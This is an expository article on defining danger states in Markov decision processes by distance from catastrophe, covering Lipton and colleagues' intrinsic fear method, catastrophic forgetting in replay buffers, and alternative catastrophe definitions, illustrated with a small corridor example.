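# Danger states in Markov decision processes: defining them by distance from catastrophe

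## Markov decision processes, catastrophes and the purpose of a danger state

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A danger state in such a process is a non-catastrophic state close to a catastrophe, such as that of a car one second from a collision. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the best-known definition, from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016), "close" means few steps away. Other definitions measure closeness by expected time, by probability, or by whether any safe course remains, and they can classify the same state differently even in very small examples.

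### States, actions, rewards and values

Markov decision processes (MDPs) come from the operations research of the 1950s and are named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. An MDP has an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent's control. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a numerical reward. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in s′ after taking a in s, and earlier states and actions do not affect it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement matters for defining danger because, if the state records a car's position but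 not its speed, a parked car and one about to hit a wall can share the same state, and no function of the state can distinguish them.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of its future rewards. Usually each reward counts for a little less the later it comes:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, and a penalty of 100 on the tenth step is discounted to about 39. Some tasks continue forever, while others are divided into episodes, such as games, that each end in a terminal state that gives no further reward. Catastrophes in the research literature are very often terminal states, such as a pole falling or a car crashing.

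A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state, and a finite MDP always has at least one. Its values v* satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

v*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v*(s′) ]

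The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the expected reward for that transition. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

The textbook's can-collecting robot illustrates the equation. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, in which case the robot receives a reward of −3 and somebody rescues and fully recharges it. This example assumes that searching otherwise brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1. It also assumes that a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.7, that a search on a low battery runs it flat with probability 0.4, and that γ is 0.9. Solving the equation gives the high state a value of 15.7 and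 the low state 14.2. On a low battery, searching is worth 13.3, waiting 13.8 and recharging 14.2, so the optimal policy recharges. The equation includes the penalty for a rescue in the value of searching on a low battery, so the low state needs no penalty of its own.

If the exact values of the states before a catastrophe already include its penalty, also marking those states as danger states looks redundant.

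### The corridor example

We will compare the definitions using a small MDP. Five of its states, H, R, E, X and C, lie in a line, and C is the catastrophe. Moves along the line always succeed. The other two states, L and N, are alternative starting states that can't be reached from the line.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| H | The agent stays at H or goes forward to R |
| R | The agent goes back to H or forward to E |
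| E | The agent goes back to R or forward to X |
| X | Every action leads to C |
| C | Catastrophe; the episode ends |
| L | Every action leads to C with probability 1/2, and otherwise to a permanently safe state |
| N | Every action leads to C with probability one in a million, and otherwise back to N |

Later sections apply each definition in turn to find which of these states are dangerous. The layout does not specify rewards because most of the definitions do not use them.

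For now, suppose that entering C gives a reward of −100, every other reward is 0, and γ is 0.9. Then X is worth −100. At E, going forward is worth −90 and going back is worth 0, so E is worth 0, and so are R and H. The agent's choice at X makes no difference, and at H and R both actions are equally good. Avoiding the catastrophe therefore depends only on comparing the two action values at E. An agent that keeps those two values accurate will always avoid the catastrophe on this line. The argument for danger states starts from learners that cannot keep them accurate.

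### How a learner forgets a catastrophe

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities must estimate each action's value from experience. In a small problem, it can keep a table with one entry for each state and action. Once the entry for "forward at E" has settled at −90, it changes only if the agent tries that action again, so learning at H does not affect it. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that such a learner never forgets what it has learned about its environment, and so eventually converges on an optimal policy.

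Tables are impractical for large problems such as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states. These problems call for function approximation, for example with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs an estimate for each action. Because the same weights produce the estimates for every state, adjusting them for H also changes the estimates at E.

Lipton and colleagues studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which stores its recent transitions in a replay buffer and draws small random batches from it. For each state and action drawn, it moves its value estimate slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The buffer is usually a queue in which each new transition replaces the oldest.

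A DQN trained in the corridor enters C many times early on, and its replay buffer fills with transitions that include the −100 penalty. The network learns to turn back at E. From then on the agent rarely visits X or C, and the old transitions gradually leave the buffer. The network's estimate for going forward at E then depends on what it is fitting in other states. If going forward is rewarded at H and R, as it would be in a task where the rewards rise towards the edge, the network is likely to extend that pattern to E. At some point the estimate for going forward exceeds the estimate for going back, and the agent enters C again.

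Lipton and colleagues argue that training on one distribution of data produces a safe policy, which then generates a different distribution, and that training on this second distribution produces a policy that leads to catastrophes again. Their title refers to Sisyphus because of this cycle.

A bigger penalty does not break the cycle. The penalty affects training only through stored transitions into C, so a transition that has left the buffer has no effect, however large its penalty. Random exploratory moves will still supply new examples, but perhaps very few. If one step in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a buffer of a million transitions holds about a hundred catastrophes, and about one in 300 training batches of 32 transitions includes one. Lipton and colleagues point out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had earlier studied, in theoretical work, how large a penalty must be to discourage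 accidents, but had not considered a learner whose data shift in this way.

The Sutton and Barto chapter presents it as a strength of reinforcement learning that it puts more effort into states the agent meets often and less into rare ones. The backgammon program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, though it might have chosen very badly in positions that never arise against experts. This does almost no harm in backgammon, but neglecting rare states is a fault when those states are the catastrophes.

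### Whether this happens in practice

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the fault. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, but a player who passes 1 falls off and the episode ends. The optimal policy is to move right below a threshold position and left above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it alternated between that policy and one that always moves right. Its rate of catastrophes per turn settled at a constant, which more training did not reduce. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a DQN's catastrophe rate also converged to a constant, and the DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes in total.

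The forgetting argument predicts a constant rate, but these are toy problems, and random exploration alone could also produce one. *Trial without Error* (2017) partly separates the two explanations. In that study, a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action, and then the agent received penalties for catastrophes without any blocking. It learned to avoid most of them, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. To find out why, the researchers examined an agent playing the video game Pong while the overseer was still blocking. It kept attempting catastrophic actions about once in a hundred episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower this rate, but switching off further learning did. Random exploration therefore cannot fully explain the attempts, and something in the continued training was undoing what the agent had learned.

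There is cleaner evidence of the buffer's role from a task without catastrophes in the present sense. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Two of their three learners lost much of the first skill as soon as the second layout began. The third, which learned from a replay buffer of a million transitions, kept the first skill until around step 1.25 million. By then the buffer had been full for some time and new data were overwriting the old. All three could handle the four layouts together when they were mixed at random, so the networks had enough capacity and forgot because they lacked the old data.

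In the parking study, the researchers changed the task, but the corridor argument depends on forgetting that occurs while the task stays fixed and only the agent's behaviour changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found such forgetting in language models trained on reasoning problems by reinforcement learning. The set of problems never changed, but under their training method a problem that the model gets right on every attempt supplies no learning signal, much as a catastrophe the agent always avoids supplies no examples. To isolate the effect, they collected the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained fresh copies of the model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. In all six settings the original order led to more forgetting, measured as the gap between a model's best success rate on each problem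 and its final one. In the worst case the gap was 12.4 percentage points, against 4.3 with shuffling. The study supports the mechanism, but none of its problems involved a catastrophe, so it does not show how often such forgetting leads to one.

The drift can also be fast. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relates forgetting to "policy churn", an earlier finding that a few updates can change a value-based learner's preferred action in a large share of states.

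### Why mark the states before a catastrophe

Keeping old examples for training can reduce forgetting, as Shen and colleagues found when they replayed past successes. Lipton and colleagues tried something similar with failures, sampling them more often than their share of the data, but saw no improvement over the plain DQN. They give little detail, so it is hard to tell how much to conclude from that. Protecting the network's weights is another option, but it helped only a little in the parking study. Nolle and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that had mattered for earlier layouts, and success on those layouts still fell by at least 0.76 on average (on a scale where 1 is perfect parking), compared with 0.90 without the protection.

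An agent that forgets less may not be safer. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared methods designed to limit forgetting with methods designed to limit safety violations. The methods designed to limit forgetting did forget less, but they had a higher total safety cost.

Another approach is to mark the states that come before the catastrophe and penalise the agent for entering them. An agent whose policy is drifting back towards C has to pass through these states, so the penalty can correct it without another catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent who scolds a child for running with a knife, so that the child can learn without stabbing anyone. Their penalty comes from a fear model, which they call the "danger model", a separate classifier trained to recognise states from which a catastrophe is likely within a set number of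 steps. The penalty helps when the agent's learned values are wrong, and would be redundant only if those values were exact and permanent.

Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to tell an agent how to reach its goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them while losing the game. By the same reasoning, an agent penalized for every visit to a danger state might give up something worth having to avoid those states. Lipton and colleagues respond by assuming that a reasonable policy never needs to come within a few steps of a catastrophe, so the penalty doesn't disadvantage a good policy. They also acknowledge that the method fails when a single action can cause a catastrophe with high probability from any state, because no state is then further from catastrophe than another.

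With this approach, the designer does not need to know in advance where in the state space the danger lies. The designer only has to be able to recognise each catastrophe when it happens, so someone must decide which states count as catastrophes.

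## How the catastrophe set is chosen

Every definition of a danger state starts from a set of catastrophe states, written C. Some researchers label these states directly, while others identify them by their reward, by the damage involved, or by whether the agent can still return to where it started. In their 2024 survey of safe reinforcement learning, Wachi, Shen and Sui found the field hard to understand as a whole because researchers represent safety constraints in many ways and have hardly explored how these representations relate. Two specifications can classify the same state differently, and changing C also changes the danger states around it.

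### Labelling catastrophes as they happen

A catastrophe detector is a function f with f(s) = 1 if s is in the catastrophe set C and f(s) = 0 otherwise. It can be a sensor, a written rule or a person watching. Its output depends only on the agent's current state, so it can be built without knowing the transition probabilities. A bump sensor, for example, registers a collision without any model of how cars move. Lipton and colleagues use a detector of this kind (in Atari games, it detects the loss of a life) and find danger states by looking back over the steps before each catastrophe.

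The best argument for a detector is that failures are usually easy to recognise. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls failure states "typically easy to define" and gives the example of a robot that has fallen to the ground.

A detector of this kind can identify a failure only after it happens. García and Fernández point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before anyone can label it, which for a helicopter means crashing. A designer could instead write a function in advance that specifies which states are forbidden, but García and Fernández say in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that a main difficulty of one such method is getting this function right.

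### What "avoidable" means

Lipton and colleagues limit their method to "avoidable catastrophes", which they define as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. A terrible state therefore doesn't qualify if even an optimal policy would visit it often. In the corridor example, C is avoidable for an agent that starts at H, because the agent can stay there. C is not avoidable for an agent that starts at L, because that agent enters C half the time whatever it does.

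Avoidability also depends on the rewards. The can-collecting robot receives a reward of −3 when it has to be rescued, so its optimal policy recharges on a low battery and never runs flat. If the reward for a rescue were −0.5, searching on a low battery would have a value of 14.9 and recharging 14.7. The optimal policy would then search, and 40% of those searches would end with a flat battery, so a flat battery would no longer be an avoidable catastrophe.

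Rare visits alone do not make a state a catastrophe. If staying at H gave a reward of 1 per step and nothing else gave a reward, the optimal policy would never visit R, which is harmless. Choosing the catastrophe set therefore requires prior knowledge that a state is harmful and that a good policy can do without it. "Rarely" is also open to interpretation. An agent at N has a one in a million chance of entering C at each step, but it never leaves N otherwise, so it is certain to enter C eventually.

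### Whether the reward can identify catastrophes

A designer who has already written a reward function may not want to write a second set of labels. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a transition fatal if its reward r is below a safety threshold τ:

r < τ

The threshold applies to the reward for a single transition, not to the return. In the corridor, where entering C gives −100 and every other reward is 0, a threshold of −40 picks out only the transitions into C. The same threshold on the return would also pick out X, worth −100, and L, worth −50, although no catastrophe has happened in either. Hans and colleagues use a separate term, "supercritical", for a state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition.

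This definition suits industrial plants, where the reward often already reflects damage, and it works even when the damage does not stop the plant. Hans and colleagues tested it on a simulated gas turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the strength h of a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. The reward depends only on the new state, so the threshold defines a set of states as well as a set of transitions:

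r = 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²

The first term rewards output and the second penalises humming. With τ = −1, a humming of 8 is fatal at a fuel level of 0.5, where the reward is about −1.5, but not at 0.95, where the reward is about +1.2. The extra output offsets the humming penalty, though it presumably doesn't reduce the harm to the turbine. This can happen whenever a single number combines benefits and harms.

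Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argued for defining catastrophes separately from the return. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate for the return to also measure the harm from an explosion, for example when human lives are at stake. They specify a set Φ of error states, which are "undesirable or dangerous" to enter and where the agent's control ends. A separate set Γ contains the terminal states that are not errors, such as goals. The designer can then limit the probability of ending in Φ without assigning a numerical penalty to that outcome.

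Their main experiment shows how much the two approaches can differ. A controller sets the outflow u of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward is −(u − 0.8)², which is highest, at 0, when u = 0.8. An error occurs if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. If the outflow stays at 0.8 and the inflows are exactly average, the level peaks at 0.74, so slightly higher inflows cause an error even though the reward is still 0. No reward threshold can identify that error. The available outflows run from 0.55 to 1.05, so the reward never falls below −0.0625, and a threshold lower than that would mark nothing as fatal. A higher threshold could only mark outflows far from 0.8, whatever the tank level.

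García and Fernández use a stricter test than "undesirable". They define an error state as one in which the agent's control ends with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. Their examples include car crashes, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

Both versions require error states to be terminal, and recent work often makes the same assumption. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) treats every unsafe state as one the agent can never leave, on the grounds that failures such as collisions are irreversible. *EigenSafe* (2025) sends the system to a single termination state the first time it leaves the allowed set. The assumption simplifies the mathematics because an episode can contain at most one catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of having one.

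However, the end of an episode may be artificial. An overfull tank can keep operating, and Geibel and Wysotzki had to stop their simulation deliberately after the first violation. A car can also injure a cyclist and drive on. A collision detector would put that state in C, but the error-state definition would include it only if the designer chose to end the episode there.

### Losing the way back

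Some failures involve no damage. A skier who goes down into a valley with no lift may be unhurt but unable to get out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives this example and bases safety on whether the agent can return.

They begin with a home state s₀ and imagine recalling the agent at a random time T, when it has reached some state S_T. A policy is δ-safe if a return policy exists for which

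P(the agent gets from S_T back to s₀) ≥ δ

The probability averages over where the agent might be at time T and over its uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The agent must use the same return policy in every version of the environment it thinks possible. If a way back certainly exists but is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent cannot tell which, then the outward journey is not safe.

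The main strength of this approach is that nobody has to list the catastrophes. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. An ordinary exploration method soon got the rover stuck in a crater, where a damage detector would have found nothing wrong with it. With δ set at 0.98, the rover covered more ground and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much.

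Being unable to return is not always bad, though. Geibel and Wysotzki tested their own method on a small grid with two goal states that end the episode. An agent that reaches a goal cannot return to its start, so the non-return test would class reaching the goal as a failure. The corridor has a similar case if L is the home state, because neither C nor the permanently safe state leads back to L. The test can also miss a catastrophe, since a car that has injured someone may still be able to drive home.

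Moldovan and Abbeel's definition also applies to policies, and they argue that no set of states can replace it. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, B. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. Safety depends on how often the agent takes the risk as well as on where it goes, so B cannot be called safe or unsafe on its own.

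A designer who defines danger by distance from C must still specify C. The nearest equivalent to a catastrophe set is the set of states from which even the best return policy reaches s₀ with a probability below δ. With H as the home state, this non-return set contains C and X, since the agent can return from R and E but not from X. The detector and the −40 reward threshold would give C alone. Using the non-return set as C would therefore count X, a state just before the catastrophe, as a catastrophe, and any danger zone would begin one step earlier.

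Designers can also combine these approaches. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, alongside the requirement to return.

### When the set is too small or too large

Under Lipton and colleagues' definition, a state is dangerous only if it is close to some member of C, so a catastrophe that nobody has labelled has no danger zone. If the designer of a self-driving car labels collisions but forgets canals, the states just before the car drives into a canal carry no penalty. The penalty near walls may even make the canal side of the road more attractive.

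Leaving a catastrophe out of the set can also corrupt the fear model's training data. After each step without a labelled catastrophe, Lipton and colleagues' algorithm stores the episode's earlier states, except the most recent few, as safe examples. If an episode continues after an unlabelled catastrophe, the states that led to it soon join the safe examples, and the fear model learns to give them low scores.

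A catastrophe set that is too large can rule out good policies. In the turbine simulation, each step sets the humming to 2f times its previous value or to f/5, whichever is higher, where f is the fuel level. The humming therefore builds up whenever the fuel level is above 0.5, and a cautious designer might put all such states in C. But the reward can never exceed 1 at fuel levels of 0.5 or less, and Hans and colleagues calculated that the optimal policy averages 1.166, so the optimal policy must regularly use higher levels. Those states are not avoidable catastrophes in Lipton and colleagues' sense, and an agent that kept out of them would lose at least 14% of the achievable reward. A danger zone around them would reduce the reward further, because it would also cover some fuel levels below 0.5.

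### When a catastrophe depends on history

Leaving a car's speed out of the state also causes problems for a detector. If touching a wall counts as a catastrophe at 50 km/h but not at walking pace, the designer must either add speed to the state or treat all contacts alike, including gentle ones during parking.

Where the missing quantity cannot be measured, a record of past actions can sometimes stand in for it. In one version of the tank problem, Geibel and Wysotzki's controller could not see the tank level. The time step alone said little about the chance of an overflow, but a controller that remembered keeping the outflow low would know that the tank was probably filling up. They therefore added every past action to the state:

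x_t = (t, u_{t−1}, …, u₀)

This made the problem harder to learn, since the state included up to 15 past actions. When the controllers had to stay within the limits with 90% probability, the squared deviations from the target outflow over the 16 time steps added up to an average of 0.062 for the controller that remembered its actions and 0.020 for one that saw the tank level directly. If the designer has the choice, measuring the relevant quantity is better than reconstructing it.

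Other catastrophes depend on the order of events. A hospital robot may enter both an isolation room and an operating theatre, but it must not go from the first to the second without being disinfected. No single location is a catastrophe here. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, handle such rules by adding a small memory, a finite automaton, to the MDP. For the robot, the memory q would have three values: clean, contaminated and violated. Each new state s′ updates it through a fixed rule Δ, which uses a label L(s′) describing what is true in that state:

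q′ = Δ(q, L(s′))

The enlarged MDP has states (s, q), and C consists of every pair in which q is "violated". Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of breaking the rule in the original MDP equals the probability of reaching C in the enlarged one. The method covers any rule whose violations can be detected with finite memory after finitely many steps. It increases the number of states, so a robot with 100 possible locations would have 300 states.

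Distance from catastrophe then has to be measured in the enlarged MDP. A contaminated robot at the door of the operating theatre is one step from C, while a clean robot there would first have to go to the isolation room and come back.

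## Danger as being few steps from catastrophe

Once a designer has chosen the catastrophe set, the simplest way to measure a state's distance from it is to count steps. Lipton and colleagues did this, and the March 2018 version of their paper formally states the resulting definition (Definition 2.1).

### The definition and its two parts

The definition needs a distance, d(s, c), which is the length of the shortest sequence of transitions that leads from state s to catastrophe state c. Definition 2.1 begins with a supposition. The designer knows in advance that an agent following the optimal policy rarely encounters states closer than k to any catastrophe, where k is the danger radius. Given that knowledge, a state s is a danger state if

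d(s, c) < k for some c in C

We write d(s) for the distance from s to the nearest catastrophe. A catastrophe state has distance 0, so the formula includes C, although the term "danger state" is useful mainly for the states around C.

The inequality is a reachability condition, so it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on the rewards. The supposition about the optimal policy does depend on the rewards, so it can fail while the distances stay the same. Suppose that in the corridor each entry into E gives a reward of 1 and entering C still gives −100. An optimal agent that starts at H will walk to E and then alternate between R and E forever, spending about half its time at E. E is two steps from C, so at radius 3 it satisfies the inequality and the supposition fails. Taken literally, the definition then gives no danger states at that radius. At radius 2 the supposition holds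 again, because the agent never enters X.

A designer who is wrong about the optimal policy won't notice this from the distances, and will penalise E anyway.

### Searching backwards from the catastrophe

If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a short search finds every distance. It starts from the set S₀ = C. Each round adds every state from which some action can enter the current set with positive probability:

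Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ { s : for some action a, Σ p(s′ | s, a) > 0 }

The sum runs over the states s′ in Sₙ. The distance d(s) is the number of the round in which s joins the set. A state that joins in round n can reach, in one transition, a state that joined in round n − 1, and if it had a shorter route to C it would have joined earlier. The danger set for radius k is complete after round k − 1. In the corridor, the search gives these distances:

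| State | Shortest route to C | d | Within radius 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Already there | 0 | Yes |
| X | X → C | 1 | Yes |
| L | L → C | 1 | Yes |
| N | N → C | 1 | Yes |
| E | E → X → C | 2 | Yes |
| R | R → E → X → C | 3 | No |
| H | H → R → E → X → C | 4 | No |

The permanently safe state that L can lead to never joins the set, so its distance from catastrophe is infinite. A radius of 2 would leave out E, and a radius of 5 would cover the whole line.

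The search requires only the possible transitions, not their probabilities, and needs to examine each transition no more than once. This makes it practical for a grid or a small simulated plant, but not for backgammon or a game whose states are screen images.

The phrase "some action" means something different when the search starts from a safe set. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, run the same kind of search for deterministic systems, outwards from a set of safe target states, and prove that the round in which a state joins equals its distance in steps. They aim to train a backup policy that brings a robot back to a small safe region as fast as possible. Because the agent chooses the actions, a distance of three in their setting means that a competent agent can be safe in three steps, whereas in a search from C it means that the agent can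 reach a catastrophe in three steps if it makes the worst choices and has the worst luck.

That pessimism suits a learner whose value estimates drift, since such a learner may come to prefer any action. But the distance counts steps rather than mistakes. The agent has to make two wrong choices to reach C from R, but only one from E, because X leads to C whatever the agent does.

### What the distance measures

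Lipton and colleagues measure distance along trajectories rather than between the features of two states, so states that look almost the same can be far apart. For example, a cleaning robot might move 10 cm per step on a quay where a glass barrier has a narrow ledge on its water side. On the ledge, the robot is one step from falling in. Just inside the barrier, it is more than 50 steps from falling in because the nearest gap is 5 metres away. An overhead camera would produce nearly identical images of the two positions, so a definition based on image differences would have to treat them alike. With step distance, any reasonable danger radius includes the ledge position and excludes the one inside the barrier.

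The same property makes step distance hard to learn. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but here the correct output jumps from 1 to more than 50 across a sheet of glass. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) faced a related difficulty in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, which uses a simulated drone and a version of Cart-Pole. Their agent explores until a network estimates that it would need too many steps to return to a set of safe states, and then a separate safety policy takes over. The true number of steps jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible. They argue that a continuous network will smooth over this jump and so make some unrecoverable states look recoverable.

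To fix this, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues added a distance in state space. The agent also receives a continuous signal h(s), which is positive only in failure states, and the safety policy takes over if h(s) comes close to 0. They reason that an unvisited state is probably safe if it is near known safe states and far enough from failures. This is plausible for the angle of a pole, which changes gradually before the pole falls, but it would be wrong at the glass barrier. A designer who substitutes feature distance for step distance assumes that the features change noticeably as the catastrophe approaches.

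Step distance is also asymmetric, unlike ordinary distance. E is one step from X, but no sequence of transitions leads from X back to E. Similarly, Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover could enter a crater from its edge but not get back out. The distance to C therefore measures how quickly an agent could get into trouble, but not whether it could get out. With a radius of 5, a car sliding on ice towards a wall 30 steps away would count as safe for most of the slide, even if no action could stop it.

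Finally, the count depends on the length of a time step. A car one second from a collision is ten steps away if its controller acts ten times a second, but two steps away if it acts twice a second. A radius of 5 marks the car as in danger only in the second case, though the physical situation is the same. The radius therefore has to change with the control rate. Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by defining recovery within a horizon T of physical time and checking the path at points within it.

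### How the wording changed

The definition became more exact over four versions of the paper, but it also lost something. In November 2016, Lipton and colleagues described danger only informally, saying that a dangerous state might lead to a catastrophe "within a short number of steps and with substantial probability". Their assumption that a reasonable policy keeps its distance was equally informal.

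The May 2017 version introduced the distance along trajectories, which made "a short number of steps" precise but did not account for "substantial probability". Under the 2016 description, N would probably not have been a danger state, because its chance of catastrophe in any short period is tiny. But the 2017 distance counts every possible transition, so N is as close to catastrophe as X. A footnote in the 2018 version substitutes mean passage time where transitions are random, which amounts to a different definition.

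The assumption about the optimal policy also changed. In October 2017, it was that an agent following this policy "never encounters" states within the radius. By March 2018, the wording was "rarely encounters". This is easier to satisfy, because a gust of wind can occasionally push even a perfectly flown drone towards a wall, and a single such event would make the October assumption false. However, "rarely" has no fixed meaning without a number, which Lipton and colleagues give only when they bound the return that an agent can lose.

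### What one number can convey

The best argument for the definition is that it lets a designer express useful knowledge about an enormous state space with one number. Nobody can list every dangerous screen in an Atari game, but a designer may well know that a good player is seldom within five steps of losing a life. That knowledge and a catastrophe detector are enough to classify every possible screen as dangerous or not.

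Lipton and colleagues present the danger radius as a middle course between two kinds of earlier work. Methods that alter the reward to discourage risk in general require little prior knowledge, but they change the agent's objective everywhere. Methods that rely on expert knowledge may require an unreasonable amount of it, such as a set of policies already known to be safe. Using a danger radius requires knowing only one modest fact, and the penalty applies only near catastrophes.

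There is some experimental evidence that the number of steps to catastrophe is informative. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents on Island Navigation, a grid world in which entering water ends the episode with a penalty. The agents saw an image of the whole grid. Each episode used one of four layouts at random, so they could not simply memorise a route. One group of agents also received the distance from their cell to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. In an open grid, this equals the step distance.

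The agents that were not given their distance from the water learned low value estimates for all states. They ended up moving between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. The agents that were given the distance learned low values for cells next to water and high values for cells three steps away, explored more of the island, and converged on an optimal policy. Early penalties had kept the first group from exploring enough to finish the task, so in this case the distance helped agents explore more as well as act more safely.

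The experiment supports using the distance more than it supports using a cut-off. Mani and colleagues gave the agent the distance as an extra input and let it learn how to use it, whereas Definition 2.1 records only whether the distance is within the cut-off. They also argue that even the distance is too simple in general, because a single number cannot express both immediate and later risks. Their method instead predicts a probability for each number of steps to the next unsafe state.

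### Estimating the distance from experience

In a large problem, the fear model has to learn from past episodes which states are close to catastrophe. Its training labels are based on the number of steps the agent took before each catastrophe, which may be more than the shortest route requires.

Suppose an agent in the corridor visits R, E, R, E, X and C in that order. It is four steps away from the catastrophe on its first visit to E and two steps away on its second. If visits fewer than three steps before the catastrophe are labelled dangerous, the first visit to E is labelled safe and the second dangerous, although E's distance is 2 both times. A classifier trained on both labels will give E a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how the agent tends to behave after reaching it. If the agent later learns to turn back every time, all new examples of E will be labelled safe.

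The cut-off also differs between parts of the work. In the 2016 version, the text describes labelling the k states that lead up to a catastrophe, but the pseudocode labels k + 1 of them. The formal definition covers only distances below k. With a radius of 3, the cut-off is therefore three, four or two steps before the catastrophe, respectively. This difference matters a good deal at such a small radius, though it would matter little at a radius of 20.

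More exploration brings the labels closer to the true distances. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) used a danger set of states from which a collision followed within two steps. This corresponds to a radius of 3, though they too identified the states from visited trajectories. Their agent trained for 4,000 episodes on a 10 by 10 grid, where it had to get past an obstacle that moved up and down. Its exploration rate was 0.6, so it often acted at random and had many chances to find the short routes to a collision.

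They then trained a classifier to recognise these states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the straight-line distance between them. The classifier was right 92% of the time, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed danger states and false alarms, was 0.83. In three new 15 by 15 grids, an agent that switched to a cautious policy whenever the classifier detected danger had significantly fewer collisions than one that explored freely.

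However, the new grids contained blocked cells, unlike the training grid. A blocked cell between the agent and the obstacle could lengthen the route to a collision without changing any of the three features. Entezami and colleagues labelled states by steps, but their classifier had to infer the label partly from a distance in space. Like the camera on the quay, it could therefore classify a state as dangerous when the obstacle was nearby but many steps away.

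### When every state is one step from catastrophe

In a fully connected MDP, the agent can move from any state to any other in one transition, so every state outside C has a distance of 1. A radius of 1 marks only the catastrophes as dangerous, and a radius of 2 marks every state. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails in this case.

Penalising every state equally can make causing a catastrophe the best policy. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But if a catastrophe ends the episode, it also ends the penalties. Suppose entering the catastrophic state C gives a reward of −100, there are no other rewards, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent receives a penalty of λ for every state it enters. Staying safe forever then gives a return of −10λ, while entering C immediately gives −100 − λ, which is the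 higher return if λ is above about 11.1.

Few real environments are fully connected, but some come close. On a two-way road with steady oncoming traffic, a driver can cause a head-on crash at almost any moment by turning the wheel. If the car takes about a second to cross the centre line and the controller acts once a second, the car is one step from catastrophe for nearly the whole journey. If the controller acts ten times a second, the crash is about ten steps away, and a radius of 5 does not mark normal driving as dangerous. The choice of time step can therefore cause part of the problem.

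Random transitions cause a version of this problem that is harder to fix. X, L and N all have a distance of 1, although the next step is certain to be fatal at X and almost never is at N. N is even rated closer to catastrophe than E, where a single wrong choice is fatal. Shortening the time step would not help if the accident at N could still happen at any moment.

Lipton and colleagues' own test problem, Adventure Seeker, has this flaw. Its noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the length of one move. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a player in the middle of the hill could fall off on the next move. That would take noise of 49 standard deviations, which has a probability of around one in 10⁵²³, but any positive probability makes the distance 1. Every position on the hill is therefore a danger state at radius 2. Without the noise, the middle of the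 hill would be about 50 steps from either edge.

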